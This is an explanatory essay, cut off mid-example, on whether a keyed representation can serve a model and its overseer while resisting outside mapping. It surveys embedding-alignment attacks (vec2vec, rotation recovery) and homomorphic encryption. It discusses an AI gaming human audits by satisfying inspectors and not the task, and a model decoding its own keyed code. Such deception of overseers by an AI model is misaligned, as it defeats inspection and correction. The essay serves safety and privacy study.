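# Can a Representation Be Useful to a Model and Readable with a Key, yet Closed to Everyone Else?

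## What the question asks and why it arises

A neural network converts its input, such as a sentence, a molecule or a photograph, into lists of numbers and computes with them. These lists are its internal code. Training determines what they mean, so people have to work out afterwards which patterns of numbers stand for which concepts. Most research on this tries to make the code easier for anyone to read. A more unusual goal is a code that its developers can read with a secret key but that nobody else, perhaps not even the network using it, can connect to human concepts.

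People disagree about whether such a code could exist. Some argue that it could not, because the relations among concepts that make a code useful also let outsiders decipher it. Encryption looks like a counterexample, especially homomorphic encryption, which lets a party compute on data without decrypting it. Engineers have also scrambled data with secret transformations much weaker than encryption, hoping these would protect it well enough. These groups are often answering different questions, so it helps to specify what each party is trying to do and what it has to work with.

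### An AI that knows chemistry and nothing about people

Suppose a developer trains a powerful AI on materials chemistry and keeps everything about people out of the training data, including novels, chat logs and ratings by human judges. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant, both then affiliated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave several reasons for wanting something like this. The reason they develop furthest concerns audits. In their example, an AI designs a transit system for a new city, and people inspect the design before anyone builds it. If the AI has no model of human judgement, a design that looks good is fair evidence of a good design. If it has one, parts of the design may suit the inspectors and not the city, and the inspection will not catch this because it relies on the same human judgement. They compare the case to a pupil who studies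 past tests instead of the material.

Their other reasons are mostly about accidents. In a system that contains human preferences, a bug such as a flipped sign in front of the objective can cause harm aimed at exactly those preferences. The same bug would cause less targeted harm in a system built around puzzles. A good model of human psychology also makes manipulation easier, and a system that accurately represents people's values gives an extortionist something to threaten. They add that a detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer, and that modelling agents might produce agent-like parts inside the system, though they think this last extra risk is small. They do not claim that these reasons are decisive. An AI without human models is harder to put to use, and even an abstract puzzle carries a little information about its designer.

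The developers of the chemistry AI still want to look inside it, if only to check that it is doing chemistry. For that they need a map showing which direction in its code represents which concept, such as brittleness or toxicity. But if the system's concepts match human ones closely enough for the overseer to read them, the same match will help the system interpret any human text that later reaches it by accident.

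*Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) is a long conversation between Garrabrant and the alignment researcher Rohin Shah about this kind of trade-off. In Shah's summary, the main argument against avoiding human models is that it rules out human oversight of the system's internals, since a system overseen in this way is likely to learn about its overseers in order to satisfy them.

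A secret key seems to let the overseer read the representation while keeping it unreadable to everyone else. Even if it works, it is only a partial remedy, because overseers who feed their verdicts back into training pass human preferences to the system however well the key conceals the code. A key might block the other route, in which the system or an outsider matches the code to human concepts by comparing the two.

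### The parties and the three demands

The model does the task. The overseer holds the key and wants to read the code. The unkeyed mapper has no key and tries to match the code's concepts to known concepts by comparing the code with its own labelled data or embeddings (its reference set). Somebody also has to generate the key, apply it to every input and guard it.

The overseer will often do that last job too. But if a training pipeline encodes millions of inputs, the machines that run it also hold the key, and an intruder on those machines could take the key without having to analyze the codes' geometry. The mapper may be an outsider who has copied a database of codes, or it may be the model itself, which handles codes constantly and would only need something on the human side to compare them with. For the chemistry AI, people worry that the model will be the mapper.

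Write X for an input (a compound, say), K for the key, and

Z = E(X, K)

for the code, where E is an encoding procedure that may be public. Let Y be the answer to the task, perhaps the compound's melting point, and let C be a concept that the overseer cares about, perhaps whether the compound is poisonous to people. R is the mapper's reference set. A code that does what the developers want has to meet three demands:

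1. The model can do its task from Z about as well as it could from X. This is task competence.
2. The overseer can recover C from Z and K.
3. The mapper cannot recover C from Z and R.

"Cannot" here means that seeing Z should not let the mapper do better than it could with R alone. Accuracy by itself doesn't show whether Z helped, because if one compound in twenty is poisonous, a mapper that always guesses "harmless" is right 95% of the time without looking at anything. "Cannot" could also mean either that no computation would succeed or only that no feasible one would, and the difference is large.

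The difficulty is in meeting all three demands together, since any two are easy to meet. An ordinary network with a published dictionary is competent and has a code that anyone can read. If the code is encrypted with an ordinary cipher, the keyholder can read it and the mapper cannot, but the model can do nothing with it. A code that keeps only the melting point serves the task and reveals little about poison, as long as melting points are poor predictors of poison, but then the overseer learns nothing about poison either.

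### Embeddings, and how to match them without a dictionary

An embedding is the list of numbers that a network assigns to one item. It can be thought of as a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where similar items get nearby points. In the standard example, which Roads and Love (2019) give in *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, a program trained on a lot of text puts cats and dogs close together because the two words appear in similar contexts.

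Much useful computation on a representation depends on the geometric relations between its points, not on their individual coordinates. Rotating all the points together changes the coordinates but preserves every distance, angle and list of nearest neighbours, so a secret rotation is the simplest candidate for a key. If K is a rotation matrix and Z = KX is the rotated data, then ‖Kx − Ky‖ = ‖x − y‖ for any two items x and y. In *An Attacker's View of Distance Preserving Maps for Privacy Preserving Data Mining* (2006), Liu, Giannella and Kargupta point out that standard methods that group records by distance, or classify a record by its nearest neighbours, therefore give exactly the same results on the rotated data. They then examine how much such a rotation conceals.

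Withholding the key to a representation may conceal less than one would think. Given a table of distances between forty unnamed towns, someone with an atlas and enough patience could name them all, since very few towns have the same distances to thirty-nine others. Unsupervised alignment works the same way, finding a map between two representations from their structure alone, without any matched pairs. If the towns were evenly spaced around a circle, the atlas would not help, because every town would have the same set of distances to the others.

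Roads and Love put the same thought in terms of concepts. Each concept has what they call a "unique signature", its pattern of similarities to all the others, and this signature recurs in other systems that describe the same world. They built separate embeddings from text, images and audio, then scored possible pairings between two of them, such as words with images, by how closely the similarities in one matched those in the other. A hundred concepts can be paired in about 10^158 ways, only one of which is right. The correlation between a pairing's score and its accuracy was only 0.16 with 10 concepts, but rose to 0.67 with 30, 0.96 with 100 and 0.98 with 300. A larger vocabulary therefore makes each concept easier to pick out. Concepts have no unique signature if there are only two of them, because the single distance between them is the same for both, or if every concept is equally similar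 to every other.

This shows that the signal exists, but not that anyone could find the right pairing among 10^158 possibilities. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024) later ran such a search in *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*. They had people rate how different the two colours in each pair looked, using 93 colours, and had OpenAI's GPT-4 rate the same pairs from the colours' hexadecimal codes. An algorithm then received both sets of ratings with the labels removed and looked for the correspondence that best preserved the differences. It matched 91.4% of the colours correctly, where chance would give about 1%.

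The matching rate in that study was 11.8% for the older GPT-3.5 and 4.3% for LAB, a standard numerical colour space. Yet by the usual measure, LAB's table of colour differences was nearly as close to the human table as GPT-4's, with a correlation of 0.71 against 0.77. A table can therefore broadly resemble the human one, with a correlation only slightly below GPT-4's, and still fail to match almost all individual colours. GPT-4 had also learned about colour from human writing, an advantage that an AI trained on chemistry alone would lack.

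### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, which lets us quantify how much a code reveals. The number of bits is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions a sensible guesser still has to ask. If a sample is equally likely to be iron, copper, salt or sugar, its entropy is 2 bits, because two well-chosen questions identify it. In general, the entropy of a variable C is H(C) = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c), summed over the possible values of C.

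Mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing reduces the uncertainty about another: I(C; Z) = H(C) − H(C | Z), where the last term is the average entropy left over once Z is known. Let C be the identity of the sample, and let the code Z be 0 for a metal and 1 for anything else. Whoever sees the code has two candidates left, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, so the code and the sample share 1 bit. (Kumar and Garrabrant put their worry about audits in these terms: human modelling raises the mutual information between the system's outputs and the judgement of the people who check them.)

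A secret coin toss can serve as a key to the code. The keeper tosses the coin and swaps 0 and 1 if it lands heads. To anyone who did not see the coin, a single code then shares 0 bits with the sample, while the overseer, who saw it, still gets 1 bit. It is therefore easy to make the code for one sample readable only with the key.

When the keeper reuses the key, say by using one toss for a thousand samples, the mapper can see which samples belong to the same group. If it also knows that nine in ten samples are metals, it can infer that the larger group is the metals and so work out the key. If exactly half are metals, it can sort all thousand samples into the two groups without error but can't tell which group is the metals. A fresh toss for every sample would hide the groups from the mapper, but also from a model without the key, which may need them to do its task.

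In this notation, the overseer needs H(C | Z, K) to be close to 0, and the demand on the mapper's side is that I(C; Z | R), the information that the code adds to the reference set, also be close to 0. Mutual information counts everything that a party with unlimited computing power and time could extract. This is a limitation when the subject is encryption, because a code can contain a great deal of information in this sense that no existing computer could extract.

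### What the mapper has to work with

Cryptographers classify attacks by what the attacker can get hold of, and the same classification works for codes.

With code-only access, the mapper sees codes and knows in general terms what sort of data they stand for, but has no matched pairs. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) assumes roughly this access for its translation method, vec2vec. A thief has stolen a database of text embeddings from an unknown network, knows the language of the texts, and has a different embedding network. Liu and colleagues studied a similar case in which a secret rotation hides the records and the attacker also has an independent sample from the same population. Their attack relies on the records being more spread out in some directions than in others. A rotation changes those directions but not the amount of spread along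 each, so the attacker matches the axes of the sample to those of the codes in order of spread, then tests which way each axis should point. On three attributes from a census database, with a sample about 5% of the size of the original data, the attack recovered records very close to the true ones.

Known-plaintext access adds original items that the mapper knows to be among those encoded. In cryptography, the name usually implies that each original comes paired with its encoded version. Giannella, Liu and Kargupta (2009), in *Breaching Euclidean Distance-Preserving Data Perturbation Using Few Known Inputs*, explain why the weaker, unpaired version is realistic. A patient whose hospital releases rotated records knows the contents of her own record and that it is in the release, but not which row it is. Because the rotation preserves distances, a few such patients can match their records to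 rows by looking for rows that are the same distances apart as their records. They then pick a rotation at random from those that fit the matched pairs and use it to estimate other people's records. With 4 known records in a dataset of 16 dimensions, the attack could estimate an unknown record to within 7% with a probability above 0.8. Giannella and colleagues say that an attacker with no prior knowledge can recover very little.

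Under chosen-plaintext access, the mapper can have items of its choice encoded under the key. An outsider has this access if a service encodes whatever users submit and the outsider can see the results. This allows a crude attack, which needs no geometry, on any code that always encodes the same item the same way. The mapper guesses the item, has the guess encoded, and checks whether the result matches the encoding it is trying to read.

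How much a mapper can learn from the weights, the learned numbers that make up a network, depends on whether they include the encoder with the key built in. If they do, the mapper can encode anything and may be able to read the key directly. If they belong only to the model that works on the codes, the mapper can run that model and see its answers, which gives it a melting point for every code but not the key. This difference is crucial when a model acts as its own mapper, and it is a reason to apply the key outside the model, though a model may not be able to inspect its own weights at all.

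### What counts as success

Mappers can also have different goals. The most modest is to tell which of two items a code represents. Cryptographers test this by having an attacker name two items, receive the code of one, and say which it was. An attacker who reliably does better than chance has broken the scheme. A code that keeps similar items close together under a fixed key fails this test against a mapper with chosen-plaintext access, because the mapper can have a near neighbour of one of the two items encoded and check whether the result is close to the code it received.

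Matching requires more: the mapper is given a set of codes and a list of known items, and must pair each code with its item. The colour experiment was a matching task. Naming means saying what a code stands for, such as that a compound is poisonous, even when the compound is on nobody's list. Since C is a concept, the code meets the third demand only if the mapper cannot name what it stands for.

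An October 2026 experiment suggests that a mapper can name the category an item belongs to even when it cannot match the item to its exact counterpart. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, aligned image embeddings with text embeddings from separately trained networks, using no image-caption pairs. The method was poor at matching. On average, about 15% of the candidates ranked closer than the true partner, compared with 50% for random guessing and 0.06% for CLIP, a system trained on 400 million pairs. But when the task was to assign an image to one of ten everyday categories, the alignment was right 47.4% of the time, where chance is 10%. It placed images in roughly the right region of the text space but mostly failed to pair them with their exact partners. An overseer worried that outsiders might learn which compounds are poisonous would therefore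 take little comfort from their failure to identify individual compounds.

So whether a useful code "must leave exploitable structure" depends on the combination of access and aim. Suppose the keeper applies a secret rotation to a perfectly round cloud of points, spread equally in every direction. Rotation preserves distances, so a mapper with code-only access can tell which items are similar. If its only other data is an independent sample from the same cloud, it can't learn anything more. The attack by Liu and colleagues fails here, as they note, and any other attack would too, because a round cloud looks the same after every rotation, so the codes contain no information about which rotation the keeper used.

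The mapper may instead hold slightly noisy copies of the same items that the keeper encoded, in an unknown order. *Aligning Embeddings and Geometric Random Graphs* (Even, Ganassali and colleagues, 2024) analyses this case, in which each point of one cloud satisfies y_i = Q x_π(i) + σ z_i, where Q is the unknown rotation, π the unknown order, z_i random noise and σ its size. The paper proves that the best-fitting answer recovers almost all of the order and almost exactly the rotation when the noise is small and the number of dimensions is much larger than the logarithm of the number of items but much smaller than the number of items. The data therefore nearly determine the order and rotation under these conditions, but finding the best fit is a hard computation in general. A mapper with chosen-plaintext access can avoid that computation by having as many linearly independent items encoded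 as there are dimensions, then solving a set of linear equations for the key.

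## The view that any useful and readable code can be mapped

A mapper with access only to the code cannot map a perfectly round cloud, but a trained network is unlikely to produce one. For example, metals resemble other metals more than they resemble sugars, and a network that predicts melting points will probably use that similarity. The most pessimistic view of keyed codes, which builds on this point, is that a code with enough structure to be useful to a model and readable to an overseer also has enough structure for an outsider to match its concepts to human ones, whatever the key.

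Nouyep, Puys and Salva (2026) come close to this view in *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality*, a study of search engines. Some databases store secretly transformed embeddings so that a search service can find similar texts without holding the original embeddings. They observe that the transformation has to preserve enough structure for the search to work, but making the originals hard to recover would require hiding that same structure. They make no universal claim and say that their measurements cover only certain published schemes. No published work seems to make the universal argument in full, so the version below combines parts from separate papers.

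### Five premises and who rejects them

1. A code from which a model can do its task well keeps the relations among items that the task depends on.
2. The overseer's decoder relies on regularities in the same code.
3. A key that only changes the code's axes, or the names of its items, leaves those relations intact.
4. The mapper's reference set has similar relations among its own items.
5. The relations are distinctive enough to fix which item in the code matches which item in the reference set.

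So the mapper can match the code's concepts to known ones without the key.

Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. Premise 3 covers only keys that change axes or names, but the argument works only if it covers every key that leaves the code usable. Under premise 5, only one matching fits, but the mapper also has to find it in a reasonable time.

People who see encryption as a counterexample reject premise 1 because homomorphic encryption lets a party compute correct answers from codes whose visible geometry is unrelated to the relations among the originals. They also reject premise 2, because a decoder that has the key can use regularities that do not exist without it. In the coin-toss example, the overseer could read a single code, but nobody else could learn anything from it.

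Engineers who protect data with keyed transformations mostly accept the first three premises, though some add noise so that the relations hold only approximately. They doubt that premise 5 helps a real mapper with limited data, time and access. A more theoretical objection is that several matchings fit a symmetric structure equally well. The chemistry AI gives a reason to doubt premise 4, since there may be nothing on the human side to compare its code with. Defenders of premise 4 can appeal to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a conjecture that well-trained networks converge on similar representations.

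Premise 1 is easiest to defend for search, because ranking items by similarity requires a code that preserves similarities. Narrower tasks require much less, as the example of the code that keeps only melting points showed. The argument therefore needs premise 2, that the code must hold enough information for the overseer's concepts as well as for the task.

### What a rotation leaves unchanged

Premise 3 has a short proof when the key is a rotation. Write the embeddings of all the items as the columns of a matrix X. The table XᵀX then holds the inner product of every pair of items, which is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. A rotation matrix Q satisfies QᵀQ = I, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is. Hence

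(QX)ᵀ(QX) = XᵀQᵀQX = XᵀX.

All inner products stay the same, and so do all lengths, angles and distances, because they depend only on inner products. For example, ‖x − y‖² = x·x − 2x·y + y·y. Reflections and reorderings of the coordinates also satisfy QᵀQ = I, so the proof covers them too. Renaming the items only reorders the rows and columns of the table.

The converse is a standard result in linear algebra. If two sets of vectors in the same space have the same table of inner products, some rotation or reflection maps one set onto the other. A secret rotation therefore hides only the choice of axes.

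The overseer's decoder can be preserved in the same way. Suppose it scores how poisonous a compound is by taking the inner product of the compound's embedding x with a fixed direction w. After the rotation, the keyholder uses Qw instead of w, and every score stays the same because (Qw)·(Qx) = w·x. The poisonous compounds therefore still lie towards one end of some direction in the rotated code, but a mapper doesn't know which direction and has to work it out from the relations.

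Designers of rotation schemes accept this view. In *Privacy from Symmetry*, Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues (2026) modified language models so that a server can run them on embeddings the user has secretly rotated. The server returns a rotated result, which the user rotates back. They acknowledge that the server still sees the vectors' lengths, the distances between them, any repeated words, and the attention scores, which set how much each word influences the others. They say that recovering the user's words remains possible in principle, but that the rotation turns it into an alignment problem.

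The number of possible keys is a poor measure of the protection, because a mapper that works from XᵀX does not need to guess the key, just as someone solving a newspaper cryptogram does not need to try every possible alphabet. This is true even for a rotation in 768 dimensions, a common size for text embeddings, which takes 294,528 numbers to specify, more than anyone could guess.

For the same reason, an attack built for the original axes is a poor test of a key. *Transform Before You Query* (2025) describes a method that transforms embeddings before they reach a search service, and tests it with Vec2Text, a program that reconstructs a text from its embedding. BLEU, a score for overlap with the original wording, fell from about 52 to below 3. As Jha and colleagues note, this kind of program must be trained separately for each embedding space. Its failure on transformed embeddings is therefore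 weak evidence that a mapper that aligns the two spaces first would also fail.

### Four names from six distances

A small example shows how relations can fix names. Suppose that the mapper's reference set places four substances on a line, with iron at 0, copper at 1, salt at 4 and sugar at 6. The six distances between them are all different:

| | copper | salt | sugar |
|---|---|---|---|
| iron | 1 | 4 | 6 |
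| copper | | 3 | 5 |
| salt | | | 2 |

The keeper now reflects the line, shifts it by ten units and replaces the names with code words. The mapper sees Amber at 6, Birch at 10, Cedar at 4 and Dune at 9, but can use only the distances between them. The largest distance, 6, is between Birch and Cedar, so they are iron and sugar in some order. The smallest, 1, is between Birch and Dune, so they are iron and copper in some order. Birch is in both pairs, so it must be iron, which makes Cedar sugar and Dune copper. Amber must then be salt, and its distances of 4 to iron, 3 to copper and 2 to sugar confirm this.

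The reference set does not have to be exact. The mapper used only the order of the values in the table, and neighbouring values differ by 1, so errors of less than half a unit would not change that order. But if the substances were at 0, 1, 5 and 6, the line would be symmetrical and the mapper could not tell one end from the other.

Errors in real data can be large enough that a partly wrong pairing scores higher than the right one, which Roads and Love call a misleading pairing. They found that a mapper can compensate by collecting more reference sets. Their measure of alignment is 1 if no wrong pairing outscores the right one and 0 if they all do. With ten concepts, adding audio embeddings to the text and image embeddings raised alignment from 0.50 to 0.61. In a test with a larger vocabulary, noise in the image embedding lowered it from about 0.99 to 0.85, and using five noisy image embeddings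 raised it to about 0.95.

The remaining errors are more likely to fall within a category than across categories. Confusing two items from the same category, such as two fruits, lowered the score by 0.16% on average, while confusing items from different categories, such as a fruit and a musical instrument, lowered it by 1.31%.

### Translation without shared texts

In the four-substance example, the keeper and the mapper had the same items. Jha and colleagues imagine a database thief whose own texts may not overlap with the stolen collection at all, so there may be nothing to match item by item. Their method, vec2vec, instead learns to translate a stolen embedding by predicting the one that the thief's own encoder (the network that turns texts into embeddings) would have produced for the same text.

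vec2vec translates embeddings through a shared latent space, a set of coordinates it learns for both encoders. A small network called an input adapter maps the stolen embeddings into this space, and a second adapter does the same for the thief's own. A common network T processes both kinds, and output adapters map the results into either encoder's embedding space. If A₁ is the input adapter for stolen embeddings and B₂ is the output adapter for the thief's space, the translator is F = B₂ ∘ T ∘ A₁, which applies A₁, then T, then B₂. A second translator, G, maps the thief's embeddings into the space of the stolen ones.

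The thief has no correct translations to train on, so the training penalizes signs of a bad one. An adversarial loss uses discriminators, networks that learn to tell translated embeddings from genuine ones, and penalizes the translator when they succeed. It also penalizes the translator when other discriminators can tell which encoder an embedding in the shared space came from. This pushes the two sets of embeddings toward the same overall distribution, but a translator could come close to matching the distributions while sending texts about football to the region for cooking.

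Three further losses limit such errors. The reconstruction loss penalizes ‖R(u) − u‖², where R(u) is the embedding u after it has been mapped into the shared space and back to its own encoder's space. The cycle-consistency loss penalizes ‖G(F(u)) − u‖², where F translates u into the other encoder's space and G translates it back. The distance-preservation loss penalizes translations whose inner products with one another differ from those in the target space. This loss uses the same table of inner products that a rotation leaves unchanged.

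All of these components seem necessary. For one pair of encoders, the full method ranked the right embedding first for 91% of texts. When Jha and colleagues removed any one of the distance-preservation loss, the cycle-consistency loss or the discriminators in the shared space, that figure fell to 0%, and the average rank of the right embedding was close to chance.

The main test used two disjoint sets of one million short passages from a collection of user questions and answers from Wikipedia. One encoder embedded the first set and another embedded the second. They used five encoders, which gives twenty directions of translation. After training, they translated the embeddings of new passages and checked whether each translation was closer to its true counterpart than to any other embedding in a batch of 8,192. The share that passed, called top-1 accuracy, ranged from 0.82 to 1.00. Random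 guessing would succeed about once in 8,192 tries.

Six of the twenty results prove little, because they come from pairs of encoders built on the same pretrained network, or backbone. For these pairs, the untranslated embeddings already matched at least 99% of the texts. The other fourteen directions join encoders with different backbones, and the untranslated embeddings scored 0.00. Standard optimal-transport methods, which look for the best overall match between two sets of points, also scored 0.00, even though they were given embeddings of the same texts on both sides. Vec2vec's full range of 0.82 to 1.00 comes from these fourteen directions. It also worked with a much larger encoder, Qwen, which has 2,560 dimensions where the others have 768, though with batches of only 1,024.

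The translators coped less well with other kinds of text:

| Texts translated | Candidates | Top-1 accuracy, different backbones |
|---|---|---|
| New passages from the training collection | 8,192 | 0.82–1.00 |
| Tweets | 800 | 0.53–1.00 |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 0.01–0.60 |

Even in the worst result on medical records, the right answer ranked about 1,400th on average, compared with about 4,100th by guessing. But a real thief might do worse than the table suggests, because the translators had trained on a million encyclopaedia passages embedded by the supposedly unknown encoder. A thief who had stolen only a hospital's embedded records would have to train on those.

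The results on naming are mixed. Jha and colleagues compared each translated medical record with 2,673 disease descriptions and counted a success if any of the ten closest applied to the patient. The success rate was between 0.09 and 0.36 depending on the backbones, compared with 0.03 to 0.20 without translation and 0.76 to 1.00 when a single encoder had embedded both the records and the descriptions. For tweets sorted into 19 topics, translated embeddings did about as well as genuine ones. They also used a program to turn the translated embeddings of 50 emails from the energy company Enron back into text. For some pairs of encoders, up to 80% of the resulting texts revealed something about the original email, according to GPT-4o, though the test counted any information at all.

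Embeddings from CLIP, the image-and-text system, were harder to translate. Accuracy ranged from 0.00 to 0.72, depending on the other encoder and the direction of translation. This suggests the method depends on how similarly the two encoders learned, as premise 4 implies.

Training was also unreliable. With a shared backbone, 14 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy within a fixed training time, but only 3 of 15 did with different backbones. Each full run took one to seven days on a graphics processor. The method also needs many stolen embeddings. When the thief had a million embeddings of their own but only 10,000 stolen ones, top-1 accuracy for one pair was 0.01. It rose to 0.81 with 50,000 stolen embeddings and 0.92 with 500,000, but a million brought no further gain.

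### A map that is almost a rotation

*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) gives reason to think that these difficulties came from the method rather than from mapping itself. Dar guessed that the map between two text encoders is linear and close to a rotation, and that finding it does not require discriminators.

His method first centres each cloud on its average and scales every embedding to length 1. It then divides each cloud into 20 clusters, on the assumption that both collections have the same recurring themes even if they share no texts, and takes the centre of each cluster as a landmark. For each side it computes a table S of the similarities between landmarks, and looks for the pairing π that maximizes

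Σᵢⱼ S(A)ᵢⱼ · S(B)π(i)π(j),

where A and B are the two sides. The sum is largest when high similarities fall on high ones and low on low. On the four-substance line, the same idea with distances in place of similarities, counting each pair once, gives the right naming a score of 91, which is 1² + 2² + 3² + 4² + 5² + 6². Swapping iron and copper gives 89.

Twenty landmarks can be paired in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways, too many to check, but an approximate solver finds good pairings within seconds. Some matches will still be wrong, so the method repeats the clustering and matching 30 times and pools the results. It then describes every text by its similarities to the landmarks and pairs each text on one side with the average of its 50 nearest neighbours on the other. Next, it computes the rotation that best fits these approximate pairs. Further rounds of matching and fitting refine the map.

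Dar used 60,000 texts, with about 26,000 on each side for fitting and the rest for testing. Top-1 accuracy was between 0.96 and 1.00 in all twenty directions, and a run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor. The method reached 0.96 in the direction where vec2vec had its lowest score, 0.82, but did slightly worse than vec2vec in a few others. For one pair of encoders, some runs settled on a poorer map, though accuracy was still around 90%.

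This is the best evidence for the pessimistic view, and it applies directly to secret rotations. Two encoders that start from different backbones end up with codes that differ by roughly a rotation, which acts like a random key, and Dar's method removes it. Adding a deliberate rotation would not protect the code, because two successive rotations are equivalent to a single rotation. Centring, clustering, comparing similarities and fitting rotations all work equally well on rotated data, so apart from random variation, the rotated code would be no harder to map with this method than the original.

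Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu (2026) search for the rotation more directly in *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching*. They turn one cloud until its dense regions fall on the dense regions of the other. To test the rotation, they used it to connect the first part of one image classifier to the last part of another. On a set of handwritten digits, the joined network was right 96.55% of the time, against 96.79% when they computed the rotation from 1,024 known pairs. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in a hundred categories, the figures were 31.20% and 34.51%.

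Their search often settles on a wrong rotation, so they ran it fifty times for each set of images. They found that a high fit score goes with a good alignment, so someone mapping without labels can keep trying and recognize when they have succeeded. But the two classifiers in each pair had the same design and had learned the same task. On CLIP and on English and French word embeddings, the method often still needed some pairs already known to match. Narayanaswamy and colleagues suggest that the outcome depends on how little symmetry the geometry has.

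Premise 4 has limits even when two encoders process the same texts. *Vector Linking via Cross-Model Local Isometric Consistency* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared the distances that two encoders assigned to pairs of texts. The distances were strongly correlated for similar texts (above 0.8 at short range on one benchmark), but the correlation fell to nearly zero for dissimilar texts. The encoders placed the same texts near each other but arranged these groups differently relative to one another.

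Chen and colleagues therefore describe each text by its distances to nearby texts whose matches they already know, which requires 15 to 30 known pairs. With 15, they found over 90% of the matches between two partly overlapping collections, but a mapper with access only to the code has no known pairs. Their finding seems to conflict with Dar's success in matching broad themes. This may be because his landmarks average over many texts, which could cancel distortions that affect single pairs. The two studies also used different encoders.

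### From ordinary embeddings to every code

Developers trained all the encoders in the vec2vec and mini-vec2vec experiments to place similar texts close together so that anyone could search them, and designed none of them to resist mapping. The experiments also favoured premise 4, because the passages on both sides came from the same collection. High accuracy under these conditions shows that unfamiliar axes offer little protection, but a designer willing to give up some accuracy or speed to make mapping difficult might still succeed.

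Several studies have tested codes designed to resist mapping, but so far they provide little evidence about a mapper who has access only to the code. Nouyep and colleagues examined schemes that use secret rotations, some of which also add noise or bend the coordinates. An attacker with 200 to 400 pairs of original and transformed embeddings could undo the transformation well enough to reproduce at least 80% of the top ten search results. Noise limited the accuracy of the recovery, but the attacker needed about the same number of pairs. Larger embeddings also gave little extra protection, because most of the variation lay in a fraction of the dimensions.

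In a different test, the attacker had no pairs and saw only the codes. Each group of documents had its own key, and the attacker could sort the codes by group almost perfectly. This showed which codes shared a key, but not what any of them was about.

*Privacy-preserving inference on hosted models* (2026) describes a learned transformation that disguises the words a user sends to a language model on someone else's server. An attacker with chosen-plaintext access observed how the transformation shifted the attacker's own inputs, estimated the main directions of the shift, removed them from other users' traffic and looked up the nearest known words. Because of this attack, the paper makes no claim of privacy. It does not test an attacker who only watches ordinary traffic, and it warns against concluding that every attack would succeed.

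Yukhimchuk and colleagues report a better result for the defender. The right word was among an attacker's ten best guesses more than 35% of the time without the rotation, and at most 1.3% of the time with it. But their strongest attacks tried to align the model's rotated weights with the public ones, rather than compare the geometry of many embeddings with a reference set. They also warn that reusing a key, or letting an attacker learn some of the original texts, may allow stronger attacks than those they ran.

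Even successful experiments on more ordinary encoders could not close this gap, because the claim also covers codes that nobody has built yet. Impossibility theorems for instance encoding come closer to a general result, but they use a strict definition of privacy. To establish the full claim, its defenders would have to show that any key that leaves the code usable by the model and readable by the overseer can only change axes and names. The proof for rotations does not establish this, because it assumes that the key preserves inner products, and a cipher is designed to destroy such visible relations.

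## The view that encryption is a counterexample

A model can compute with relations that are not visible in its code, as cryptographers have long known. The pessimistic argument assumes that it can't, and a short arithmetic example shows why that assumption is false.

### Adding numbers that nobody else can read

Suppose the overseer wants a model to add 3 and 4 without seeing either number. The overseer picks two secret digits, 9 and 5, and adds one to each number modulo 10, keeping only the last digit. 3 + 9 gives 2, and 4 + 5 gives 9. The model receives 2 and 9, adds them by the same rule and returns 1. The overseer subtracts the secret digits, 14 in total, and gets −13, which is the same as 7 modulo 10.

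The model has done its task, and the overseer can read both inputs and the answer. Without the key, the mapper learns nothing about the original digits. If the overseer draws each secret digit at random, a code digit of 2 is equally likely whatever the original was, so P(Z = 2 | X = x) = 1/10 for every x and I(X; Z) = 0. This holds even if the mapper has unlimited computing power and a perfect reference set. The codes also don't preserve the distance between the originals, which are 1 apart while their codes are 7 apart. Other secret digits could have produced a different gap.

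Taken literally, then, the claim that a useful and readable code *must* expose its concepts is false. But this code has a high price. As with the coin toss, the overseer needs a fresh secret for every item. If both numbers had used the digit 9, they would have become 2 and 3, which are visibly neighbours. (Shannon proved that secrecy this strong always needs about as much key as message.)

The method also works only for sums, including sums with publicly known weights. To get twice the first number plus the second, the model computes 2 × 2 + 9 = 13 and returns 3. The overseer does the same with the secret digits, 2 × 9 + 5 = 23, subtracts the resulting 3, and gets 0, the last digit of 2 × 3 + 4. Products are different. The model would return 8, from 2 × 9, where the right answer ends in 2. If the originals are x₁ and x₂ and the secret digits k₁ and k₂, the error is

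x₁k₂ + x₂k₁ + k₁k₂,

which depends on the hidden numbers as well as the key. The overseer could decode the inputs to work it out, but at that point the overseer might as well do the multiplication. Neural networks need products of hidden numbers, so masks alone will not run one.

### Hiding from a mapper with limited time

The key can be short and reusable if the overseer only wants to stop mappers that have to finish in a reasonable time. *Probabilistic Encryption* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1984) introduced the standard definition of this kind of secrecy, called semantic security. An encryption scheme is semantically secure if seeing a message's ciphertext (its encrypted version) barely improves an efficient program's chance of working out anything about the message, including partial facts such as whether a compound is poisonous or whether two compounds are similar. This definition is equivalent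 to passing the cryptographers' test with two named items.

A scheme that always encodes an item the same way fails that test against a mapper with chosen-plaintext access, so encryption has to be random. Goldwasser and Micali's scheme encrypts one bit at a time, using a public number N that is the product of two secret primes. To encrypt a 0, the sender squares a random number modulo N. To encrypt a 1, the sender also multiplies the square by a fixed public number that is not a square modulo N, which nobody knows how to check quickly without the primes. Each bit has an enormous number of possible ciphertexts. Multiplying two ciphertexts gives a ciphertext for the sum of their bits modulo 2, so this scheme can already add hidden bits. One key works for any number of items.

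### Arithmetic on noisy codes

Arbitrary computation on encrypted data took another twenty-five years. Gentry's *Fully Homomorphic Encryption Using Ideal Lattices* (2009) gave the first construction that allows unlimited addition and multiplication. Many later schemes rest on learning with errors, a problem Regev introduced in 2005. A toy version of such a scheme shows how they work.

Let the secret key be s = 123, and do all arithmetic modulo 1001. To encrypt a digit m, the overseer picks a random number a and a small random number e, the noise, and releases the pair (a, b), where

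b = a·s + 10e + m.

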